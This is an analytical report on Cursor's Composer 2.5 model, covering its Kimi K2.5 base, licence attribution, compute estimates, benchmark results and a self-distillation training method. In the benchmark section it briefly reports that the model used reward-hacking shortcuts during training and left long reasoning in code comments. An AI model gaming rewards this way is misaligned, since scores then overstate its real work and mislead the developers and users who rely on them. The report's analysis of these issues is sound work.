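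The most direct way to check the base model would be to compare Composer 2.5's parameters with Kimi's, but only Kimi's are public. A model trained from another's parameters normally stays measurably closer to them than one trained from a random start. The changes during training can be gradual. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor had to send updated parameters to Fireworks after every step, and the differences compressed to a few gigabytes for a model of about a terabyte.

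| Test | What the tester needs | Can an outsider run it on Composer 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked identifier | Readable network traffic | Not by the March method, which Cursor blocked |
| Tokenizer | Token counts for chosen text | Perhaps; Moonshot staff managed it for Composer 2 |
| Matching first tokens | Replies to bare prompts | Not reliably, because Cursor's harness adds instructions |
| Multiple-choice fingerprint | Kimi's parameters and Composer's written answers | In principle |
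| Order of training data | Moonshot's training records | No, though Moonshot might |
| Comparison of parameters | Both models' parameters | No |

Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own software, without a general programming interface that would accept a bare prompt and return the model's probabilities. This rules out or weakens most of the tests. An outsider with hardware large enough to run Kimi could still compute the fingerprint, then put the 160 multiple-choice prompts (40 questions in four orders) to Composer inside Cursor. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the public evidence for Composer 2.5 is mostly Cursor's own statements.

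### Did Cursor start again from Kimi?

In the launch post, Cursor says that Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, "the same open-source checkpoint" it used for Composer 2. This identifies the original base model but not all the training that followed. The description would be true whether Cursor went back to Kimi's parameters and repeated all of its own training with an improved recipe, trained the finished Composer 2 further, or started from a copy saved after some continued pretraining but before reinforcement learning.

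The plainest reading is that Cursor made a fresh start with Composer 2.5. If it had kept training Composer 2, it would more naturally have said that the new model was built on Composer 2. Cursor's documentation does say that, though "builds on" may just mean that one product succeeds another. The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also describes a fresh start, in which Cursor took Kimi's open weights and gave them further pretraining on code. That seems to be the newsletter's interpretation, as Cursor has not described the sequence itself.

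Cursor switched optimizers from AdamW to Muon, which suggests that at least some of the continued pretraining was new. In the launch post, Cursor says one Muon step takes 0.2 seconds on "the 1T model". That size matches Kimi's, so the passage is unlikely to be only about the much larger successor that Cursor is training with SpaceXAI.

But a developer can apply a new optimizer to any saved copy of a model. If Cursor had resumed the old training run exactly where it stopped, it would normally have kept AdamW, which carries running averages over from step to step. A new run with Muon could have started from the original Kimi, a partly trained Composer 2 or the finished model. Cursor had intermediate copies, because it used one from the middle of Composer 2's continued pretraining to train the layers that predict several tokens ahead. It also had a reason to try Muon from any of these starting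 points, since Moonshot had pretrained Kimi K2 with a variant of it.

A finished Composer 2 is a less likely starting point, though still a possible one, because continued pretraining goes back to plain text prediction, which can weaken the habits a model acquired in reinforcement learning. Cursor seems to have done much the same thing to Kimi, however. Moonshot says that it released the post-trained K2.5, and the European Open Source AI Index says in its *Kimi K2.5* entry that it found no weights from before that stage. "Base model" often means a model before post-training. If Cursor used the public checkpoint, as the words "open-source checkpoint" imply, its model was a base only in the looser sense of a starting point. Cursor might instead have received an earlier copy privately from Moonshot, but neither company has said so.

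The difference matters most for explaining the improvement. If Cursor started fresh, Composer 2.5's 11-point gain on CursorBench would compare two complete training recipes. If Cursor continued from Composer 2, the gain would measure what extra training added to the old recipe, and Composer 2.5 could have inherited anything Composer 2 learned from its training data, including mistakes. The claim in *Model Drop* and on Cursor's product page that 85% of the compute went into Cursor's own training is consistent with both, but Cursor could settle the question by saying which it did.

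### What the Kimi licence requires

Cursor's obligations to Moonshot under the public licence are the same whichever copy it used. Moonshot released K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence lets anyone use, change, sell and sublicense a work, provided they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added a condition, which a user quoted in full in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* Anyone who uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" for a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" "Kimi K2.5" on the product's user interface.

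Cursor has far fewer than 100 million users, but meeting either threshold is enough. In March, the newsletter Natural 20 gave Cursor's reported annualized revenue as $2 billion. That is about $167 million a month, the figure the blog WhyOps used. It is more than eight times the revenue limit, so Cursor would exceed the limit even if the reported figure were several times too high.

The relevant product seems to be the whole editor, because customers use and pay for Composer through Cursor, and the clause refers to the interface of the product that earns the revenue. Cursor could argue that the product is Composer alone, but that would be a strained reading. On that reading, Composer would need to bring in about 12% of the company's revenue to reach $20 million a month, and Cursor does not publish Composer's share. Cursor's further training does not help its case much either, because the clause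 expressly covers derivative works.

The clause's wording has gaps. Moonshot first used it for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and within days people began to question it on a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?* ("badgeware" is software whose licence makes others display its maker's name), asked whether the clause would apply to someone who only used Kimi to clean data for training another model, what counted as a derivative work, and how to count users when the licence allowed sublicensing. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, later called the modified licence "janky". Cursor's case is more straightforward than most of Duan's examples, since Cursor says that it trained Kimi's parameters further and sells the result. Only the question about sublicensing is directly relevant to its defence.

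The clause requires no payment from a company that displays the name. Du's complaint in March was partly about payment, but if Moonshot was entitled to fees, it was under another agreement.

### The Fireworks arrangement as an answer

Cursor says it had such an agreement through Fireworks. Moonshot supported this in the note Willison reproduced, calling the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership". Whether the agreement removes the duty to display the name depends on what kind of agreement it was.

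A copyright owner can license the same work to different customers on different terms, so Moonshot may have given Fireworks a separate commercial licence that let Fireworks's customers build on Kimi without displaying its name. In that case, the public licence would not govern Cursor's use, and Cursor's revenue would be irrelevant. Moonshot's wording fits this explanation best, because nobody needs special authorization to use a model under a public licence.

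Alternatively, Fireworks may have relied on the public licence and passed its rights on to Cursor. The answer would then be much weaker, because someone who passes on a conditional permission cannot ordinarily remove the condition, and Cursor's product would still be well over the revenue limit. Cursor might reply that the clause applies to "your" products and that the licensee was Fireworks. Duan's question about sublicensing matters here, but if the reply worked, any large company could avoid the clause by renting the model from an intermediary, and Moonshot is very unlikely to have intended that.

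The agreement would also have to cover more than Moonshot's short statement describes. Moonshot wrote that Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks's "hosted RL and inference platform". But according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Fireworks ran the model to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, while a separate training cluster calculated the parameter updates and sent them to Fireworks. Cursor had already done its continued pretraining with its own software. Cursor therefore held a copy of the parameters and changed them, and a licence that covered only hosted access would leave much of that work under the public terms.

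None of this makes a lawsuit likely. Moonshot owns the rights that Cursor would have infringed, and it publicly congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement authorized. A customer who thinks the name should appear normally has no standing to enforce someone else's licence. The arrangement therefore resolves the licence question for Composer 2 well enough in practice and plausibly in law, though nobody outside the companies can check this without the contract. Cursor has not published even that much about licensing for Composer 2.5. The same agreement may well cover it, since the base model is the same, but Moonshot's statement was about Composer 2.

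There is also no good evidence that Cursor ever displayed the name "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface, as the clause requires. When Composer 2 came out, WhyOps found the name nowhere in the interface. On the day Cursor released Composer 2.5, Digital Applied wrote that it was still unconfirmed whether the interface showed the attribution. Cursor does name Kimi on some of its web pages about Composer 2.5, but those pages are not part of the user interface, so they don't satisfy the public licence if it applies. A visible label next to Composer 2.5 in the editor's model menu probably would.

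## Checking how much of the model is Cursor's own training

Cursor's Lee Robinson said in March that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model, which leaves three quarters for Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its share at 85%. It has never published the total compute, but outsiders can make a rough estimate from Moonshot's token counts. Benchmark scores are a better guide than compute shares to what the extra training achieved.

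### The two compute figures

The 85% figure comes from Cursor. In the launch post, Cursor showed the training compute only as a chart, but it states in a caption on its product page that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". (The page is now named Grok Build, a name Cursor adopted on 30 November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* repeats the figure and attributes it to Cursor, so it is not independent confirmation. The Decoder also calls it a share of the "compute budget", which sounds like Cursor's own spending. But the chart has separate bars for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's training, so the total includes work that Moonshot did.

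Let *B* be the compute used to train the base model. If *B* was a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total was 4*B* and Cursor's part was 3*B*. If *B* was 15% of Composer 2.5's total, the total was *B* / 0.15, or about 6.7*B*, and Cursor's part was about 5.7*B*. Cursor therefore put about 1.9 times as much compute into Composer 2.5 as into Composer 2.

That ratio is uncertain. Robinson said "about" a quarter, and a true share of 22% or 28% would change the ratio to 1.6 or 2.2. He also didn't say whether he was counting Kimi K2 as well as K2.5. AI Insight Log read the bars for the two Kimi models as 7.5% each. If Robinson counted only K2.5, Cursor's part of Composer 2 would be 1.5*B*, and the ratio would be 3.8.

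The amount of new training also depends on whether Cursor started again from Kimi or continued from Composer 2, which the company has not made clear. If it started again from Kimi, all 5.7*B* would be new. If it continued from the finished Composer 2, 3*B* would be old and only 2.7*B* new, which is less than Composer 2 received.

The ratio also suggests that the 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks that Cursor claims is large partly because it started from a small number. If a task took about as much compute in both models, synthetic tasks used at most 8% of Cursor's compute for Composer 2, because 25 times any larger share would exceed all the compute Cursor used for Composer 2.5.

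### An estimate in FLOP

The standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Kimi uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so *N* is 32 billion and not the full trillion.

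In its technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot gives about 15 trillion tokens for K2 and another 15 trillion for K2.5. With only K2.5's tokens, *B* is 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹², or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With both models' tokens, it is about 5.8 × 10²⁴. Using the 15.5 trillion tokens often given for K2 would raise the combined figure to 5.9 × 10²⁴.

Moonshot has not confirmed these estimates, which leave out some small corrections. Moonshot started K2.5 from a copy of K2 saved near the end of K2's training, so the last of K2's tokens may not count. It also trained K2.5 on about 700 billion more tokens with longer sequences, which would add about 2%. The estimates also exclude Moonshot's post-training, for which the company gives no figure.

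The larger value of *B* fits Cursor's chart better, because K2 has its own bar. The equal token counts would also explain why AI Insight Log found the two Kimi bars equal, so Cursor may well have done much the same calculation. The table uses the larger value, and counting K2.5 alone would halve every number in it.

| Estimated compute, in FLOP | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's training (*B*) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
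| Cursor's training | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Cursor has said the larger model it is training with SpaceXAI will use ten times more total compute. If it was comparing that model with Composer 2.5, the new total would be roughly 4 × 10²⁶.

The Cursor row may be unreliable. By the same formula, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train the model on 170 trillion tokens, more than five times what Moonshot used for both Kimi models together. If all of that were reinforcement learning on rollouts of 200,000 tokens, Cursor would have run about 850 million rollouts, which is hard to believe.

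The formula ignores the attention layers, which may be part of the explanation. These layers add little compute at the 4,000-token sequences Moonshot used for most of its pretraining, but a lot at hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each of Cursor's tokens therefore took more compute, and Cursor would have needed fewer of them to reach the same total. Cursor may also have measured its share in chip time instead of FLOP. It has not said which unit the percentages use.

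### Whether the rollouts count

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts and is then trained on them. Generating a token takes about 2*N* operations and training on it takes about 6*N*, so generation accounts for a quarter of the compute for a token that is both generated and trained on. Cursor has not said whether it counts the compute used for generation.

Measured in FLOP, Cursor's share changes little depending on whether rollout generation is counted. Suppose all of Cursor's compute went into reinforcement learning. If the 85% includes rollout generation, leaving it out would lower Cursor's share to 81%. If the 85% excludes it, adding it would raise the share to 88%. The estimated total would vary more, from 3.0 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

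Rollouts could matter much more if compute is measured in chip time rather than operations. Chips usually perform far fewer operations per second when a model is generating, because it writes tokens one after another, whereas in training it can process a whole sequence at once. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Fireworks ran the rollouts for Composer 2 on separate clusters in the United States and Europe. Cursor might have left them out of the calculation simply because another company ran them. Number formats also complicate the comparison. Cursor's training cluster used 4-bit numbers for some calculations and 8-bit numbers for others, and chips process 4-bit numbers faster, so the same number of operations can take different amounts of time.

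Cursor's training was still clearly large. Moonshot had good reason to emphasize its own contribution, but it credited Cursor with "high-compute RL training" in a congratulatory post in March, which Willison reproduced.

### Why a share of compute is not a share of ability

Cursor's 85% share of the compute does not mean that 85% of Composer 2.5's skill comes from Cursor, as the results for Composer 2 show. Kimi accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's compute. If ability were proportional to compute, Kimi would also account for about 18 of Composer 2's 73.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test in which models fix reported bugs in several programming languages. But when Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 on its own, it scored 65.1.

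One reason is that training has diminishing returns. During Composer 2's continued pretraining, Cursor found that the model's error in predicting code fell log-linearly, so each doubling of compute brought a similar improvement. Going from *B* to 6.7*B* takes fewer than three doublings. Moonshot had already completed many more to get from an untrained model to *B*, and those early doublings take few FLOP.

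The later training also depends on the earlier training. Cursor's reinforcement learning compares better attempts with worse ones, so a model that fails every time learns almost nothing. An untrained network could not have fixed any bugs, so using 5.7*B* for this kind of reinforcement learning on one would probably have been a waste. Cursor's training is useful only because of the other company's earlier training, so no percentage can properly divide the credit between them.

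Cursor's results suggest that its reinforcement learning extended what Composer 2 could do, at least within the number of attempts Cursor allowed. During this training, Cursor tracked the model's average score and the share of tasks it solved at least once in several attempts, and both rose. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. If so, the average score should have risen, but the share of tasks solved at least once should hardly have changed.

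### How far Composer is ahead of Kimi

Scores for the base model and the finished product are more useful than compute for judging Cursor's contribution. The table combines results from Cursor and Moonshot. Terminal-Bench is a public test in which a model completes tasks through a command line.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's result | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's result | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
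| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| CursorBench, March version | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | none |
| CursorBench 3.1, May | none | none | 52.2 | 63.2 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi by Cursor's measurement, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Cursor described the two models' performance on this test as "similar", which fits the 0.7-point gap better than the 8.6-point one.

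The harness probably explains much of the difference. Cursor ran Kimi with Cursor's tools and a very short prompt to solve the GitHub issue, with no instructions about writing or running tests. Unlike Kimi, Composer 2 had used those tools throughout its reinforcement learning. Other models also scored lower in Cursor's harness than in their makers' own tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 lost 2.0 points and GLM-5 lost 6.4, compared with 7.9 for Kimi.

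The 8.6 points therefore partly reflect familiarity with Cursor's tools. Customers benefit from that familiarity, since they can use Composer only with those tools. But 0.7 may be a better estimate of how much Cursor improved Kimi's bug fixing in general, although it compares results from two different setups.

The gain on Terminal-Bench is more convincing, because Composer 2 beat Kimi by 14.4 points using Cursor's score for Kimi and by 10.9 using Moonshot's. The 25.3-point gain on CursorBench was the largest, but only Cursor could measure it.

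The launch table for Composer 2.5 has no row for Kimi K2.5. Against Moonshot's own numbers, which are the less favourable ones for Cursor, Composer 2.5 is 6.8 points ahead on SWE-bench Multilingual and 18.5 ahead on Terminal-Bench. Gains of that size are hard to explain by the harness alone, though Cursor may have improved the harness between March and May. Composer 2's two public scores are identical in both publications, which suggests that Cursor copied them without rerunning the model.

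The launch table also combines scores from different test setups. Cursor measured Composer itself, but used the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the public tests. This may exaggerate GPT-5.5's 13-point lead on Terminal-Bench. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1 in OpenAI's own test but 66.5 in Cursor's harness, partly because OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks, which Cursor scored as failures.

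### CursorBench as a company's own test

The known sample tasks from CursorBench resemble everyday requests. In one, an engineer reports that a scoring job succeeded on a later attempt but still ended with an error, and asks the model to check the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in a build tool. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task with only an error trace and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program. The median task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the two versions of SWE-bench that Cursor examined.

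CursorBench is probably closer to customers' work than the public tests are. It also suits Composer particularly well, because Cursor ran the tests on the same infrastructure as its reinforcement learning and with the harness in which Composer had trained. Cursor also followed scores on CursorBench tasks while Composer 2 was training. A company that tracks scores this way can tune a model to a test without training on the answers, by keeping the settings and checkpoints that score well. Cursor has not said whether CursorBench influenced such choices for Composer 2.5.

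Cursor was too confident when it wrote in March that using its own sessions was "completely avoiding train-set contamination". On its *CursorBench 3.2* leaderboard, Cursor admits that an earlier snapshot of its codebase accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data and gave that model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, so its leaderboard also ranks its owner's models, but it did disclose the contamination and it places many of its competitors' models above Composer.

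Other websites that list CursorBench scores do not check them independently. The research group Epoch AI takes its numbers from Cursor's leaderboard, and LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) marks the results as impossible to reproduce independently. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but the leaderboard shows no margins of error.

The scores are easiest to misread when they come from different versions of the benchmark. Cursor's changelog lists editing, refactoring and bug fixing as the focus of version 3.0. Version 3.1 added tasks on understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and reviewing code, and changed the grading of some editing tasks. This is why Composer 2 scored lower in May than in March, and why subtracting Kimi's March score of 36.0 from Composer 2.5's May score of 63.2 gives a meaningless number.

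Readers also cannot apply a fixed correction, because the models' scores fell by different amounts. After version 3.2 added tasks on following instructions and using advanced tools, Composer 2.5 dropped from 63.2 to 56.1. GPT-5.5 lost between 5 and 6 points at its medium and extra-high settings, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost 2.4 at its maximum setting. Composer's larger loss could mean that Cursor had tuned it to the older tasks, but it could equally mean that Composer is weaker at the new kinds of work.

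Version 3.2 provides a rough substitute for the missing comparison with Kimi. Composer 2.5 scored 6.4 points higher than Moonshot's later coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, at less than a third of the cost per task. For this kind of work and in this harness, Cursor therefore got better results from the older Kimi model than Moonshot got from a newer one.

### Independent results

The best outside evidence is *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published on 20 May, two days after the launch. Composer 2.5 placed third on the firm's Coding Agent Index, the average of three tests, with 62 points, compared with 48 for Composer 2.

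| Artificial Analysis, May 2026 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA (writing code) | 12 | 47 | 35 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (using a command line) | 64 | 66 | 2 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a codebase) | 69 | 72 | 3 |
| Index | 48 | 62 | 14 |

These results confirm that Composer 2.5 was a real improvement, but seven-eighths of the gain came from a single test of difficult coding tasks, where the model caught up with Opus 4.7. Its scores on the other two tests hardly changed. Artificial Analysis found a gain of 2 points on Terminal-Bench, where Cursor had reported 7.6. The two may have used different tasks or settings, since Artificial Analysis switched to "the full 89-task set" only in August. Still, the independent result is weaker evidence than Cursor's that Composer 2.5 improved broadly.

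The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives two more reasons for caution. The firm removed SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, the test behind most of Composer's gain, from the index in June. It added a check for reward hacking only in August, so the May scores could include tasks that an agent passed by a shortcut. That applies to every agent in the ranking, but it is relevant to Composer because Cursor had just described catching the model using such shortcuts in training.

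Price was Composer's clearest advantage. Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost per task of $0.07 for the standard version and $0.44 for the faster one, compared with $4.10 for Opus 4.7 and $4.82 for GPT-5.5 at the high-effort settings that ranked above Composer.

### Later models

Newer models have since overtaken Composer 2.5 in quality, and did so within weeks on CursorBench 3.1, the version Cursor used at launch. In a June copy of Cursor's table shared on Hacker News (davidgomes, *CursorBench 3.1 (With Fable 5)*), Claude Fable 5 scores 72.9, almost 10 points above Composer. On version 3.2, Composer 2.5 is tied for 33rd out of 53 combinations of model and effort setting. Moonshot's own Kimi K3 is ahead of it at the high and maximum settings, with 59.7 and 60.8. Composer was still good value on that leaderboard, since the only two cheaper entries, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6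 Luna, scored lower.

Artificial Analysis has replaced or revised all three parts of its index since May. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises comparing scores only within the same set of tests, so Composer's 62 points and third place apply only to May. On CursorBench 4.0, the highest score that LLMReference recorded in mid-November was 60.4, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That is lower than the 63.2 Composer 2.5 scored in May, but only because Cursor had changed the test too. Anthropic's Opus 5, for example, scored 70.0 on version 3.2 and 46.6 on version 4.0 at the same maximum setting.

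## Checking the description of the training method

Cursor's account of how it trained Composer 2.5 is believable, because researchers outside the company have published methods closely related to the main ones and got them to work. But Cursor left out most of the numbers another team would need to reproduce the training. The Composer 2 report is the best guide to the parts that stayed the same.

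### The recipe documented for Composer 2

After three phases of continued pretraining, Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning in its own harness. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes this second stage as asynchronous. Some machines ran the model on tasks while others calculated parameter updates, and neither group waited for the other. This keeps expensive chips busy, but the model may change before it has finished an attempt, or rollout. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said that a training step took five to fifteen minutes, about as long as many rollouts. Cursor loaded new parameters in the middle of a rollout so that at least the later tokens came from a recent version of the model.

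Cursor never trained on the same task twice. Later in training it chose harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning the model had needed. It also used a penalty to limit how far the model drifted during training. The penalty was based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

When a task fills the model's context window, the 200,000 tokens it can take in at once, Composer writes a summary of its work and continues from there. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote during the task, including the summaries, so training discourages summaries that lose important information. Cursor's Federico Cassano said on the podcast that rollouts could run to millions of tokens this way.

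Cursor also watched for unwanted behaviour that emerged during training. For example, the model started leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor says it occasionally added rewards to deal with such behaviour.

A separate penalty discouraged unnecessary work:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, while *k* and *q* determine the shape of the curve. If, for illustration, *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty is 2 when *x* is 3, 4 when *x* is 8 and 6 when *x* is 15. The first three units of effort therefore add as much to the penalty as the next five, or the seven after that. Cursor reasoned that users notice an extra step more in a quick job than in one that takes hundreds of steps. One effect of the penalty was that the model made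 several tool calls at once.

The podcast's host, Sonya Huang, asked Cassano what the reward signal was, and he declined to answer. She also asked whether Cursor had found a way to learn more from a long rollout than a single score at the end, and he replied, "I can't talk about that." A few weeks later, the launch post for Composer 2.5 gave at least part of the answer.

### One reward for hundreds of tool calls

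Suppose the model makes 300 tool calls while fixing a bug, and one of them is to a tool that doesn't exist. It gets an error message, tries something else and eventually fixes the bug. The attempt scores 1 and the average for its group is 0.5, so training makes every choice in the attempt somewhat more likely, including the bad call.

Over many rollouts, the mistake would become less common only if it lowered the score, and one wasted call in 300 hardly lowers it. Cursor could subtract a small penalty for the mistake, as it did for some poor tool calls in Composer 2. But if the penalty reduced the score from 1 to 0.9, the method would spread that reduction across all 300 calls. Training would need a great many examples to isolate the call that caused it.

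Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets worse as rollouts get longer, and Cursor had been making them longer. It also matters more for habits than for correctness, because a confusing explanation or an odd coding style may not affect the tests. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a teacher model can give feedback on every token, whereas the reward is one number for the whole attempt.

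### How a hint becomes a training signal

Cursor's solution, which it calls targeted textual feedback, uses the model as its own teacher. In the launch post's example, the method works roughly as follows.

1. The model attempts a task as usual. It calls a missing tool, receives a "Tool not found" error and carries on.
2. The training system inserts a short hint at the turn where the mistake happened, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
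3. The model with the hint acts as the teacher. The hint makes it less likely to choose the missing tool and more likely to choose a valid one.
4. The model without the hint is the student. For that turn only, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

If this works, the model later behaves as though it had seen the hint. The rest of the rollout still contributes to training through the ordinary reward.

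TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the system as pausing the rollout, correcting the model and letting it resume. Cursor doesn't mention a pause, and in its example the model makes the error and carries on without help. A teacher can calculate how likely each token in the student's existing answer would have been with the hint in view, so it doesn't need to write a new answer, which would be much slower.

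One way to write the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

total loss = RL loss + λ × Σₜ KL(*S*ₜ ‖ *T*ₜ)

where *S*ₜ and *T*ₜ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token at position *t*, and the sum covers only the turn with the mistake. The weight λ determines how much the hint matters compared with the reward. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise it could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the hint. For each position,

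KL(*S* ‖ *T*) = Σᵢ *S*(*i*) × ln(*S*(*i*) / *T*(*i*))

where *i* runs over the possible next tokens. The following example simplifies the choice to three tools. The last two columns show how much each tool adds to the KL divergence, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Tool | Student | Teacher | Student first, KL(*S* ‖ *T*) | Teacher first, KL(*T* ‖ *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.491 | −0.124 |
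| Right tool | 0.30 | 0.85 | −0.312 | 0.885 |
| Another valid tool | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.179 | 0.761 |

KL divergence is not symmetrical, so the result is about 1.18 nats with the student first but 0.76 with the teacher first. Cursor doesn't say which order it used, only that the loss moves the student's probabilities "toward the teacher's", which is true of both.

The choice of loss affects what the model learns. If the student gives the right tool a very low probability, a teacher-first loss still raises that probability strongly. A student-first loss raises it only weakly, because it weights each option by the probability the student already gives it, so it works mainly by making the unavailable tool less likely.

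### What the cited papers found

*Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* (2026), an outside plan for reproducing the model, says Cursor refers readers to three papers for background. TechTalks mentions two. The plan needs some care, because its author used AI agents for some of the research and wrongly treats Cursor's 85% compute figure as outside speculation. But it is right on its main point here, that Cursor cites the papers as background and doesn't claim to have used any of their methods exactly.

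In all three papers, a model learns from a copy of itself, the teacher, which is given extra information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher error messages and, where possible, a correct answer from another attempt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave it reference solutions to mathematics problems. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gave it expert examples or passages of new information. The first two papers compared their methods with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning closely related to Cursor's. The third compared its method with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

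| Paper | Task and model | Self-distillation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming contests, Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 41.2% (GRPO) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 64.0% (GRPO) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% | 37.7% (GRPO) |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Facts about recent disasters, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 80% (fine-tuning) |
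| Shenfeld and colleagues | Medical reasoning, Olmo-3-7B | 43.7% | 23.5% (fine-tuning) |

The programming result is the most relevant to Cursor. In that test, the method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also found that larger models benefited more, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tried did worse with the method than with GRPO. This makes sense, since a model has to understand a hint before it can learn from it. Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any model in these papers, which is encouraging for Cursor, although nobody has published a test at that size.

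The mathematics results for the 8-billion-parameter model are less impressive. They compare the best checkpoint from each training run, and after a fixed 100 steps, Zhao and colleagues' method scored 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best. Its advantage was that it needed only one attempt of about 1,000 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

We can't tell from the papers which direction of KL Cursor would have used. Hübotter and colleagues put the student first in their main formula, though they found a symmetrical measure more stable. Zhao and colleagues put the teacher first, which worked better for their smallest model on one mathematics test. With the teacher first, its score rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps. With the student first, it rose only to 37.5%, and by step 100 it had fallen below 36.7%. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method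 with the student first but got their best results with the teacher first.

They also report other ways this kind of training can go wrong. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current student as its own teacher with no safeguard, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its starting point and 49.3% with one that slowly followed the student. Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words, such as the connecting phrases in a chain of reasoning, could dominate the loss, so they limited how much any one token could contribute. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that their student had copied the teacher's manner along with its knowledge, and sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. They fixed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer.

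Cursor used its method for coding style and communication, so it may well have run into the last two problems. It doesn't mention either.

### Hints in long coding tasks

The tasks in those papers are short, and few of them involve more than one answer. Results for agents, which act over many turns, are mixed. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, found no improvement in agents that look up information as they work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, first showed the teacher a complete successful attempt at every turn, and the trained agent did worse than the untrained one. When they replaced the attempt with a short comment on what had gone wrong at each turn, the agent matched GRPO with an eighth as many rollouts.

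Giving feedback only where it is needed also seems to help. *HINT-SD* (2026) tested a method that first identifies the actions responsible for a failure and then gives feedback only on those actions. This method scored up to 13.6 percentage points higher than one that gave feedback at every turn, and each training step took less than half as long.

These results favour Cursor's design, which uses short hints on selected turns. Cursor's example has another advantage because the hint probably contains nothing new to the model. Composer's prompt already specifies how to call its tools, so a list of them mostly draws attention to information the model had overlooked. A student can learn to pay more attention to its prompt, but it can't learn information that only the teacher was given, and it may learn to guess if training pushes it to act as though it had that information. *One Symptom, Three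 Levers*, a review that covers only mathematical reasoning, lists the information given to the teacher among three factors behind the collapse of this kind of training.

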